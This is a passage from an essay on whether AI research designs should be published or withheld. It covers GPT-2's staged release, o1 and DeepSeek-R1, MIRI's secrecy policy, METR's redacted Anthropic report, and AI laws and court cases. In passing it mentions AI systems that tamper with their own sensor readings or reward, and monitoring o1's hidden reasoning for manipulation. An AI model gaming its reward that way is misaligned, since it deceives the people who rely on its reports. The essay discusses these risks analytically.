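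They tentatively concluded that publication makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They based this judgement on examples and, as they acknowledge, left out the wider benefits of science. The contrast with computer security looks weaker now that a model like GLM 5.3 can turn security fixes into attacks before the fixes reach users.

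Most of the worry about AIXI concerns accidents, which Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only in an appendix. In the appendix, they suggest asking the same questions about careless users as about attackers. One difference they note is that people can repair the technology itself when the danger comes from a fault in it. Few owners want a cleaning robot that edits its own sensor readings, so an explanation of that fault helps nearly everyone who reads it.

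### The counterfactual calculation

The counterfactual effect of publishing is the probability of harm if the researchers publish minus the probability if they stay silent. Suppose that once a design is public, there is a chance $q$ each year that somebody uses it to cause a disaster. Over some period, publishing now exposes the world to the design for $E_p$ years, and silence exposes it for $E_s$ years. Then

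$$\Delta = \left[1-(1-q)^{E_p}\right] - \left[1-(1-q)^{E_s}\right] = (1-q)^{E_s} - (1-q)^{E_p}$$

Take an invented $q$ of 2% and a period of ten years. If the researchers publish now, the chance of disaster is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or 18.3%. The effect of publishing depends on what would have happened otherwise:

| If the researchers stay silent | Years of exposure | Chance of disaster | Effect of publishing |
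|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else finds the design | 0 | 0% | +18.3 points |
| Others publish it after five years | 5 | 9.6% | +8.7 points |
| Others publish it after six months | 9.5 | 17.5% | +0.8 points |

If others would publish the design six months later, publishing it now does about 1/22 of the harm it would do if nobody else ever found it. When $q$ is small, the effect of publishing now is roughly $q$ times the delay. Halving the estimate of the delay therefore changes the answer about as much as halving the estimate of the danger.

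Publishing a design can lower the risk if it lets defenders start work sooner. Suppose that a complete defence takes three years to build, that defenders start only when they learn of the design, and that others would publish it in six months if the researchers didn't. If attackers have already discovered the design privately, publishing now cuts the time they have to use it from three and a half years to three, which lowers the chance of disaster from 6.8% to 5.9%. If attackers don't have it, they get three years whether or not the researchers publish, so publishing doesn't change the total exposure. In that case the researchers can reduce the risk by telling only the defenders, who can then start six months before attackers learn of the design. This cuts the exposure to two and a half years and the chance of disaster to 4.9%, provided that the defenders can keep the design secret.

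Shevlane and Dafoe would object to part of this. They take into account the chance that attackers will find the design on their own, but they think researchers should ignore the chance that another group will publish it and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

The same invented numbers show why. Suppose that ten groups will find the design, one every six months starting now, and that someone who publishes everything will find it six months after the tenth. The first group can truthfully say that its silence would delay publication by only six months, and so can each of the others. But if all ten stay silent, they delay it by five years, and the chance of disaster falls from 18.3% to 9.6%.

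This is a good reason for the ten groups to agree on a policy. It is a weaker reason for one group to stay silent when it can't influence the others and knows that the next group will publish anyway. A reasonable compromise is to count only rediscovery by people who won't follow the same rule. An author seldom knows whether others would follow it, or how soon they will rediscover the design, so it helps to look at how long secrecy has lasted in real cases.

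### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model could write coherent paragraphs, though it often took a few tries and sometimes described fires burning under water. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing, so it published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data.

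OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model and hoped to limit their number at first. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. Nobody had yet released a full-size model to the public, but two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models, did so before November. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimate in *OpenGPT-2* that training cost about \$50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided.

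People trying to replicate OpenAI's GPT-2 had trouble with the kind of details that papers leave out. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned its data, and repeated attempts to contact its researchers failed. *OpenGPT-2* nevertheless reports results similar to the original's on most of the test data. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of another attempt, describes undocumented problems with Google's AI chips that took trial and error to solve.

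The students got much of their code and many of their settings from Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington had built to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. Both the researchers, who had published the code, and the students wanted to help defenders, but anyone with worse intentions could have used the code in the same way.

Withholding the weights therefore kept a model of this size from the public for less than nine months. In that time OpenAI's partners found some signs of danger. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found hand-picked GPT-2 news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company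 thought a detector in everyday use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss spam and phishing but had found no sign that they had acted on it. It acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, looked back on the episode five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that all the misuses on the list did happen, but mostly much later, with much better systems, and with less effect than OpenAI had expected. He thinks OpenAI had imagined attackers as skilled as itself, and few are. The more annoying uses of AI grew once companies offered simple interfaces anybody could type into. Most would-be spammers in 2019 lacked the skill to use a raw file of weights, which put them below Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks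 zone.

Clark also suspects that withholding the model led to *more* replications, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. That is plausible, since the students at Brown said they meant to show how easy replication was, but nobody can know how many replications there would have been if OpenAI had not withheld the model.

The cost of training such a model has since fallen sharply. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours on one server for \$672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only \$672*. By February 2026 he had matched it in three hours for \$72, gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just \$72* (2026) reports. The same article puts OpenAI's original cost at \$43,000, about 600 times as much. Even keeping the weights perfectly secret would not have protected anyone for long, because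 the method was public.

GPT-2 turned out to do little harm, so it is poor evidence that restraint is pointless, though some people take it as proof. In the formula, $q$ was close to zero, so the effect of publishing was close to zero whatever the delay. The case is better evidence about the delay, which was well under a year for a published design that a university could afford to train.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

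Five years later, OpenAI withheld the recipe instead. On 12 September 2024 it announced o1, a language model that writes out a long *chain of thought* before it answers. On the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while its predecessor GPT-4o solved 12%.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the company had used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve the model's chain of thought, and that results kept improving with more training compute and more time for the model to think. It did not say what was rewarded or how the training worked in detail. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's reasons for hiding the rest included competitive advantage and the hope of monitoring the model's unedited thoughts for signs of manipulation.

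In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI had published an idea and the news that it worked, without the data. Outsiders then guessed at the method and were often wrong. *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, recalls an early theory that OpenAI rewarded each step of the reasoning separately and that o1 searched among possible next steps while answering. The newsletter later came to favour a simpler account in which all the searching happens during training. *o1 a technical primer* explores four hypotheses about the method.

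The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published its method along with the weights.

The method was simpler than many people had expected. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover R1, describes how DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero without human examples of reasoning. The model attempted problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek used simple rules to reward it for correct answers or working code, and for setting out its reasoning in the right format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

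DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the fix. The company collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning and repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It then trained the model on a selection of the model's best answers, mixed with material on other subjects. A final round of reinforcement learning aimed to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

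OpenAI's silence therefore kept a working recipe from the public for a little over four months. The effect of its announcement is much harder to determine. DeepSeek may have learned from it that this kind of training was worth a large amount of compute, as in the example of the company that tests a rival's method, or may already have been close to the same result. The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* noted that another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. The two companies may have finished together because both started from OpenAI's news or because both would have got there without it.

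Another possible explanation has nothing to do with publication. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's, but he gave no details. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who couldn't rule this out but thought the explanation was unnecessary because other laboratories' replications had got very good results from reinforcement learning alone. Those replications also show that other laboratories can use a published recipe. Tunstall said that R1 had "kick-started a revolution" as researchers applied its methods to other models and subjects.

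GPT-2 and o1 both suggest a delay of months. But both were working systems whose makers had shown what they could do, and several well-funded groups wanted the same thing. An unbuilt design has no such demonstration, so its readers have less reason to spend money on it, which makes publication less risky. The mixture of experts was public for decades before it was widely used. But other people also have less reason to look for an unbuilt design, so one that is kept secret might stay unknown for much longer.

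### The case for openness

Scientists publish so that others can check their work, and checking matters even more when the work includes a warning. VentureBeat observed in 2019 that the wider community could not fully verify OpenAI's results without the full GPT-2 model. EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Clark later agreed in part, writing that OpenAI had done too few experiments to justify each misuse it predicted and that this made its reasoning harder to trust.

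Openness may also help defenders. The Brown students argued that large language models were the best available tool for recognising text from other language models, and that releasing theirs was therefore a first step towards a defence. Openness can spread the benefits too. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) gives the example of languages with too little text to train a model from scratch, whose speakers can adapt a published one.

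Some of these benefits don't require full publication. OpenAI gave its partners access to the full GPT-2 model months before releasing it publicly, and they did useful research. But under this arrangement a company chooses its own examiners, who may fear losing their access if they publish something unflattering. The 2021 paper suggests that a neutral board could decide who gets early access. Similarly, a researcher could send a paper on an unbuilt design to a few critics who have no stake in it. They could find most errors in a proof, though they might miss some that a thousand readers would catch.

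A more political argument is that secrecy concentrates power. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that for many insiders, "access to classified information is the chief source of their power", and that they therefore tend to see publication as a threat to national security. A company that hides a method gets a lead over its rivals and can call the secrecy a precaution. Shevlane and Dafoe note that open research also lets outsiders see which projects a laboratory is working on.

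How much publishing a design spreads power depends on how much compute the design needs. Publishing a method that anyone can run on a single chip spreads power, including to criminals. A method that is useful only at $10^{26}$ FLOP mostly helps the handful of companies that can afford such a run, and publishing it may just save them the work of inventing it.

Someone who accepts every hazard on Bostrom's list might still prefer a firm rule of openness. Bostrom suggests that the best reason for such a rule may itself be an information hazard, because scientists who allow themselves convenient exceptions may weaken fragile habits of honest reporting. One can reply that most scientists already make exceptions for patients' records or the details of deadly viruses, and this doesn't seem to have made them dishonest about everything else.

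### The case for restraint

Researchers who withhold a design can still publish it later, but they can't take it back once it is published and people have copied it. When nobody knows how dangerous a design is, this is a reason to find out before publishing. The reason gets weaker with time, because waiting also delays any good the design would do and achieves nothing once somebody else has published it.

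Restraint also has to hold across everyone who knows the design. Bostrom and two colleagues called the resulting problem the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose that ten groups independently find a design that would be better kept secret, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

although every group is right nine times out of ten. The most optimistic group decides for everybody. The release of GPT-2 had this structure. Hugging Face and the makers of Grover held back their large models for a time, and two students published theirs. The students may well have been right, since nobody found much misuse, but if GPT-2 had been dangerous, the caution of the other groups would not have helped.

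One remedy is for a group to ask what the others have decided and to hold back if most of them have. Giving every group a veto would not solve the problem, because the curse also works in reverse. If publication needed the consent of all ten groups, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a useful paper, at least one would block it 65% of the time. The 65% figure assumes that the groups make independent mistakes, but researchers who read the same papers often make the same ones.

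Restraint is hardest to apply to safety research, because work meant to make AI safer often makes it more capable too. Paul Christiano and other researchers concerned with safety developed training from human feedback partly so that AI systems could learn aims that are hard to write down. Clark lists the same technique among the steps that led from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Work that makes AI more capable can also make it safer, as the reasoning in o1 did. On a test with difficult harmful requests, an early version of o1 gave safe answers 93% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, and OpenAI attributes this partly to the model's ability to reason about safety rules. A developer that wanted this safety gain would have had to adopt the reasoning as well.

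The risk of publishing doesn't mean that safety researchers should keep their work to themselves, because a safety method protects nobody if the companies that build powerful systems never hear of it. Some safety work also does little to advance capabilities. For example, builders can learn what to avoid from Ring and Orseau's argument that a reward-maximiser would use a delusion box, but the argument is little help to anyone who wants to make the agent cleverer. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, however, is also useful to fraudsters.

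### Features that should change the decision

The risk added by publishing a design should depend heavily on how much work the design leaves to its readers. AIXI's equation leaves them nearly all of it. Anyone who could turn it into a capable system would be about as able as the people who invented it, so hardly anyone could build the system from the equation but not have invented the equation themselves. If a design comes with tested code and runs on one chip, a great many people who couldn't have invented it could still build it. Coding agents add to their number every year, so an author should consider what readers could do with next year's tools.

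The compute a design needs is a barrier of the same kind, but algorithmic progress lowers it. Methods that make training more efficient therefore deserve special caution, even when they are harmless in themselves. A method that cut the compute needed for training a hundredfold would put every dangerous design that relies on training within reach of many more people.

Authors should also estimate how soon somebody else would publish the same design. If it is the obvious next step in a field where several companies compete, withholding the paper probably delays the design's release by months, and the delay helps only if somebody uses it to prepare. If it is an odd idea that nobody else is pursuing, the delay might last years, and the news that it works may be the most valuable part of the paper.

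Who hears about a dangerous design first should depend on what defenders could do with the information. When a few companies can remove the danger, it makes sense to tell them privately and publish later. When a defence depends on millions of people changing their habits, they need an early warning without instructions for building the system. If no defence exists and the danger is deliberate misuse, publishing the details mostly helps attackers. If the danger is that well-meaning builders would cause an accident, a description of the fault helps them avoid it, and an author can often publish that description without the parts that make the system powerful.

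Shevlane and Dafoe add that authors should judge the family of methods that will grow out of a paper, as well as the paper's own weaknesses. Critics said in 2019 that GPT-2 was useless for propaganda because nobody could steer what it wrote, but other researchers had begun to solve that problem within months. The same caution applies to a design that nobody has built yet. Readers usually have more work to do and less evidence that the work will be worthwhile, which lowers the risk of publishing the design, but both conditions can change after the paper is out.

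## Where companies and laws draw the line

An author who holds back a design is following a private rule, and organisations and governments have rules too. Different rules apply when somebody has an idea, publishes it, shares the code, trains a model or deploys it. A rule that applies at an early stage can cover designs nobody has built, but it is harder to enforce because an idea leaves fewer traces than a data centre.

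### Keeping ideas private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, drew the line at the earliest stage. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

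MIRI was looking for the right concepts for problems that nobody could yet state precisely, and it couldn't tell where a new concept would lead. It said one might resemble interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound so that the user knows how large the rounding error can be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI would want to spread a result like that as widely as possible. Another might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself. A programmer can build a system that does so without thinking much about probability theory, but people discovered modern machine learning largely through it. Such a result might help everyone build more powerful AI, perhaps years later, so MIRI argued for long delays before sharing results.

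It conceded that this worry matters less if powerful AI is close. In that case new theory has little time to influence how people build it.

The policy was also meant to help the researchers think. Several had noticed that they avoided an idea if they hadn't yet worked out whether it could make AI more capable. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. The only evidence is their own impressions, but anyone who tries to judge whether an idea is dangerous before thinking it through faces the same problem.

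MIRI expected outsiders to lose little, since few of them used its published work. But MIRI lists reflective oracles among its achievements, and Wyeth and Hutter later relied on these imaginary devices in their attempt to repair AIXI. The two might not have had them if MIRI had adopted its policy a few years earlier.

Nobody outside MIRI can tell whether the secrecy worked, because the results are secret. By the end of 2024, MIRI had concluded that research was progressing far too slowly to prevent disaster, and had shifted its main focus from research to persuading policymakers and the public (MIRI, 2024).

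### Rules for publication

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, has written guidance for the next stage. It says researchers should publish as openly as possible in most cases. If they see a risk, they can delay a paper until a defence is ready, release weaker versions first (as OpenAI did with GPT-2) or announce a publication date in advance. They can also wait for an event, such as another group being close to publishing the same work. This makes sense given the earlier calculation, because secrecy achieves very little once a rival is about to publish.

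Researchers can describe an insight but withhold the trained model, or release the model but withhold the training method. An unbuilt design has no trained model, so its author can choose only when to publish, how much to explain and whom to tell.

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can privately tell the company that maintains it. The inventor of a method for faking video has no obvious person to warn, because the method exploits the limits of human eyesight, which no company can fix. Asking around would also reveal that the method exists. The Partnership on AI also asks whether papers that discuss possible misuse give criminals ideas, and how far criminals are held back by a lack of ideas and how far by a lack of resources. One suggestion is that authors send their discussion of the risks to a conference without publishing it.

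All of this is voluntary, and the Partnership on AI lists ways it could go wrong. A competitor might launch a similar system while a careful company is still working on protections. A student might reconstruct a dangerous method from parts its inventors thought harmless. Or a company might call its secrecy responsible when it really wants to protect its intellectual property.

Leading laboratories have become more secretive. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic, and that one researcher couldn't imagine the company publishing the Transformer now. The average score on Stanford's index of how much AI developers disclose fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the questions had also changed. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, Bengio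 and Stix (2025) called companies' private development of AI a serious threat to society.

### METR's redacted report

Secrecy is easier to judge when someone independent has seen what a company is hiding. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

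METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The part of its reasoning that readers can follow relies on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

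METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If one simply subtracts that share, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR reports that it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

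That reason is credible even when the information contains no code. Suppose a rival has ten ideas for better training and enough compute to test three of them at scale. If the missing pages showed which kind of idea had worked at Anthropic, the rival could test its ideas of that kind first. This is closest to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because it would shorten the rival's search among ideas it already has.

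The redactions make the public rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Readers can examine the benchmark estimates, but they can't check why METR settled on "about twice" from a range that starts at 1.1, because some of its reasons are redacted. Trusting METR not to lie doesn't solve this, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's own team was not unanimous.

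Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had described the problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators to be honest, but argues that they shouldn't also have to trust an evaluator's verdict on hard scientific questions. She therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, though she allows some redactions to protect intellectual property. She argues that this would let companies learn safety methods from one another, bring in scientists who don't profit from speed, and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient evaluator.

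METR's disclosures show why a reader might want to see the evidence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. METR also notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Neither fact suggests that the estimate is wrong, but a reader who could see the evidence would not need to consider either.

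Outsiders who read only a company's public report can miss details in the private version, as an earlier document shows. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In a fuller version that METR read privately, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the real figure was above two, according to Brinsa. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public statement was consistent with that number, but "about two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

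### Commercial secrets and dangerous ones

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it keeps some information secret because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute or training, because it is commercially sensitive. A British parliamentary committee asked the company for METR's full report. On 4 December 2026, Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the missing information, describing it as highly commercially sensitive and able to accelerate other developers (White, 2026). White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

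The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) wrote that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

A company that cares only about profit would hide this kind of information because it would help rivals, and so would a company that fears a dangerous race, because faster rivals make the race worse. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from the redactions alone about why Anthropic made them, and its staff may well have both motives without being able to separate them.

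The two motives have different implications for who else may see the information. A parliamentary committee doesn't train language models, so neither motive gives a company much reason to refuse it a confidential copy, unless the company expects a leak. A leak is a real possibility with politicians, but that isn't the argument in White's letter.

A regulator who wanted to test a company's motives for secrecy would do well to start with withheld information that would be of little use to a rival. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. A single percentage would teach a rival almost nothing about how to train a model, so "it would accelerate others" is a weak explanation for withholding it. Anthropic may have had a practical reason for dropping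 the check, though, and the ratio could still reveal something about its plans.

### When the statutes take hold

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a developer puts a system or model on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. A paper describing an unbuilt design is neither a system nor a model, so it would fall outside the Act even without these exemptions.

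The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, so the duty can begin during training. The developer may argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the Commission can also designate a model below it. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission the power to impose fines from August 2026.

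California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers who have trained or begun to train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish a report when they release such a model. Those with revenue above \$500 million a year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state can seek penalties of up to \$1 million per violation.

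SB 53 lets a developer remove material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must then describe what kind of material is missing and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Under a similar arrangement that METR negotiated, Anthropic could remove evidence but could not stop METR from disclosing that important evidence was missing.

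American export rules control some technology as well as goods, but they exclude information that is already published, such as a paper or program that anyone can download. An engineer may therefore need a licence to email an unpublished description of a controlled technique to a colleague abroad, but not to post the same description publicly. The rules also exclude basic research intended for publication. In January 2025 the government added the weights of the most compute-intensive models to the controls but left out published weights. In May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the January rule.

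Suppose a researcher finds a way to train a capable model with less compute, and later founds a company to use that method.

| What the researcher does | EU AI Act | SB 53 | US export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the method down | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Posts the paper and code online | No duty | No duty | Excluded as published |
| Emails an unpublished version abroad | No duty | No duty | May need a licence |
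| Trains a model with $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for sale in Europe | Must notify the Commission | No duty | No duty |
| Trains one with $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | Must notify the Commission | Must report critical safety incidents | No duty |

The method also changes which models the thresholds cover. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today would take less than $10^{25}$ in a little over two years. It would then fall outside both the European presumption and the Californian definition, though it would be no less capable. This may already be happening. McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, which implies that SB 53 would not have required a release report for those models. California's lawmakers expected something like this, and from 2027 a state agency must recommend changes to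 the definition every year.

### What American courts have allowed

A government that wanted to control the designs themselves would have to stop people from publishing them. The United States tried this in 1979. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified sources and interviews, much as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had designed a simpler bomb. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print his article, and the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. The Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

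In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish its article on the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that nobody could build the bomb without enormous resources, but he thought it might let a medium-sized country build one sooner. In terms of probability times harm, the article raised the probability only slightly, but the harm would have been so large that this was enough for him.

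The order lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published its article in November. No higher court ruled on whether Warren was right.

The case gives limited support to suppressing AI designs. Warren relied on a statute written for nuclear weapons, and Congress has passed nothing like it for AI. He also knew that hydrogen bombs worked and could destroy cities. With an untested AI design, the government would have to persuade a judge that the system could be built, that somebody would pay for it, and that it would then do grave harm.

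In the early 1990s, American export rules classed strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish Snuffle, a few lines of code that turned an ordinary hash function (a method of scrambling data that nobody is meant to reverse) into an encryption system. The rules did not restrict hash functions, so Snuffle made the distinction look arbitrary. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence, and he sued. Officials later said that they objected only to the code, not to his paper. For a time, the rules let people export source code in a printed book but not on a disk, although anyone could scan or retype the printed code.

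In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in 1999. The majority held that the Constitution protects source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. It also found that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and gave authors no prompt way to appeal. The judges stressed that they were not calling all software speech. The court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could hear the case, which means the ruling is not binding. Before they could hear it, in January 2000, the government relaxed the rules and let people post encryption source code online if they notified it. Another appeals court decided later that year that source code is protected speech.

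Weights have a weaker claim to protection than a design in mathematics or pseudocode. People write such a design mainly for others to read, but nobody writes weights or can read an argument in them. American law therefore protects a design most strongly when it exists only as a written description, the stage furthest from a working system.

### A treaty that would restrict research

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI went further and proposed legal limits on everyone's AI research. MIRI had decided seven years earlier to keep its own research private. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

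The draft would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and have inspectors monitor those above $10^{22}$. It would also move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into places that inspectors can watch. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 of these chips would take about five years to reach the threshold for a ban and 18 days to reach the threshold for monitoring.

A limit on compute alone would become less effective as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, one that now needs $10^{26}$ FLOP would fit under the ban in a little over four years. Barnett's own study of 36 innovations had found that compute caps alone would probably not slow such savings dramatically. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The second category would include research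 on better ways to train one model across thousands of scattered machines, since inspectors look for large clusters.

The four researchers thought their plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once. They also warned that better methods could weaken it and that the political will did not exist. More than a year of unusually fast progress has made the warning about better methods more serious.

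Verification is the most obvious difficulty. Inspectors can count chips and measure a building's electricity use, but Hutter needed neither to define AIXI, and nine of the innovations on Barnett's list took negligible computation. To find forbidden theoretical work, a government has to watch people. The draft relies on methods such as interviews with researchers and protection for whistle-blowers. These might uncover a secret laboratory with 300 staff but would probably miss three friends working on a theory together. In the draft's defence, the three friends could not test their idea at scale, and a ban would also end the grants, jobs and conferences that turn ideas into a field.

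In the United States, a treaty against publishing AI designs would also face constitutional limits. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights, so signing one would not give the government any new power over speech. The government could more easily stop funding certain research, or prohibit experiments above a certain size, than forbid a mathematician to post a proof. A treaty that relied on funding cuts and limits on experiments would still slow research considerably, but it would not suppress unbuilt designs.

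Another objection is that an agency enforcing a ban on dangerous methods would have to know what they are, and its list would help anyone who wanted to break the ban. The companies and governments that already had the knowledge would keep it, while outsiders would lose the right to catch up and much of their ability to check what insiders were doing. This is the problem with METR's report on a much larger scale. Supporters of a ban can answer that the skill would fade, as MacKenzie and Spinardi expected of nuclear weapons design, though language models now preserve some of it.

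### Why most rules wait for training

Training is the first stage at which a regulator has something large to look for. Few organisations can pay for a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, so a rule at that stage affects a handful of companies rather than millions of researchers. Regulators can also test a trained model. With a design on paper, they would have to predict whether anyone could make it work and what it would then do, and they would often be wrong. In 1989, when a neural network could read handwritten digits, a regulator would have had no good way to tell that neural networks would become important while many other ideas came to nothing.

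As a result, nearly all the law applies after an unbuilt design has had its effect. A company can use a published method to save most of its training costs without having to explain itself to anyone until its own training run passes a threshold. The savings may keep the run below that threshold permanently.

The laws also leave a gap around methods that stay inside companies. The EU AI Act exempts development before a product reaches the market, and people dispute how far it covers a model that only employees use. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. But neither law requires a company to disclose a new way of improving its models, or how much of that work the models do.

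Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would address part of this gap. According to White, it would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, so that people stay involved in its development. The limit would apply to research rather than finished models, and human authors could still publish what they like. To enforce it, a regulator would need to measure how fast a company's methods are improving and how much of that improvement is due to AI. Anthropic removed much of the evidence on both from METR's report.
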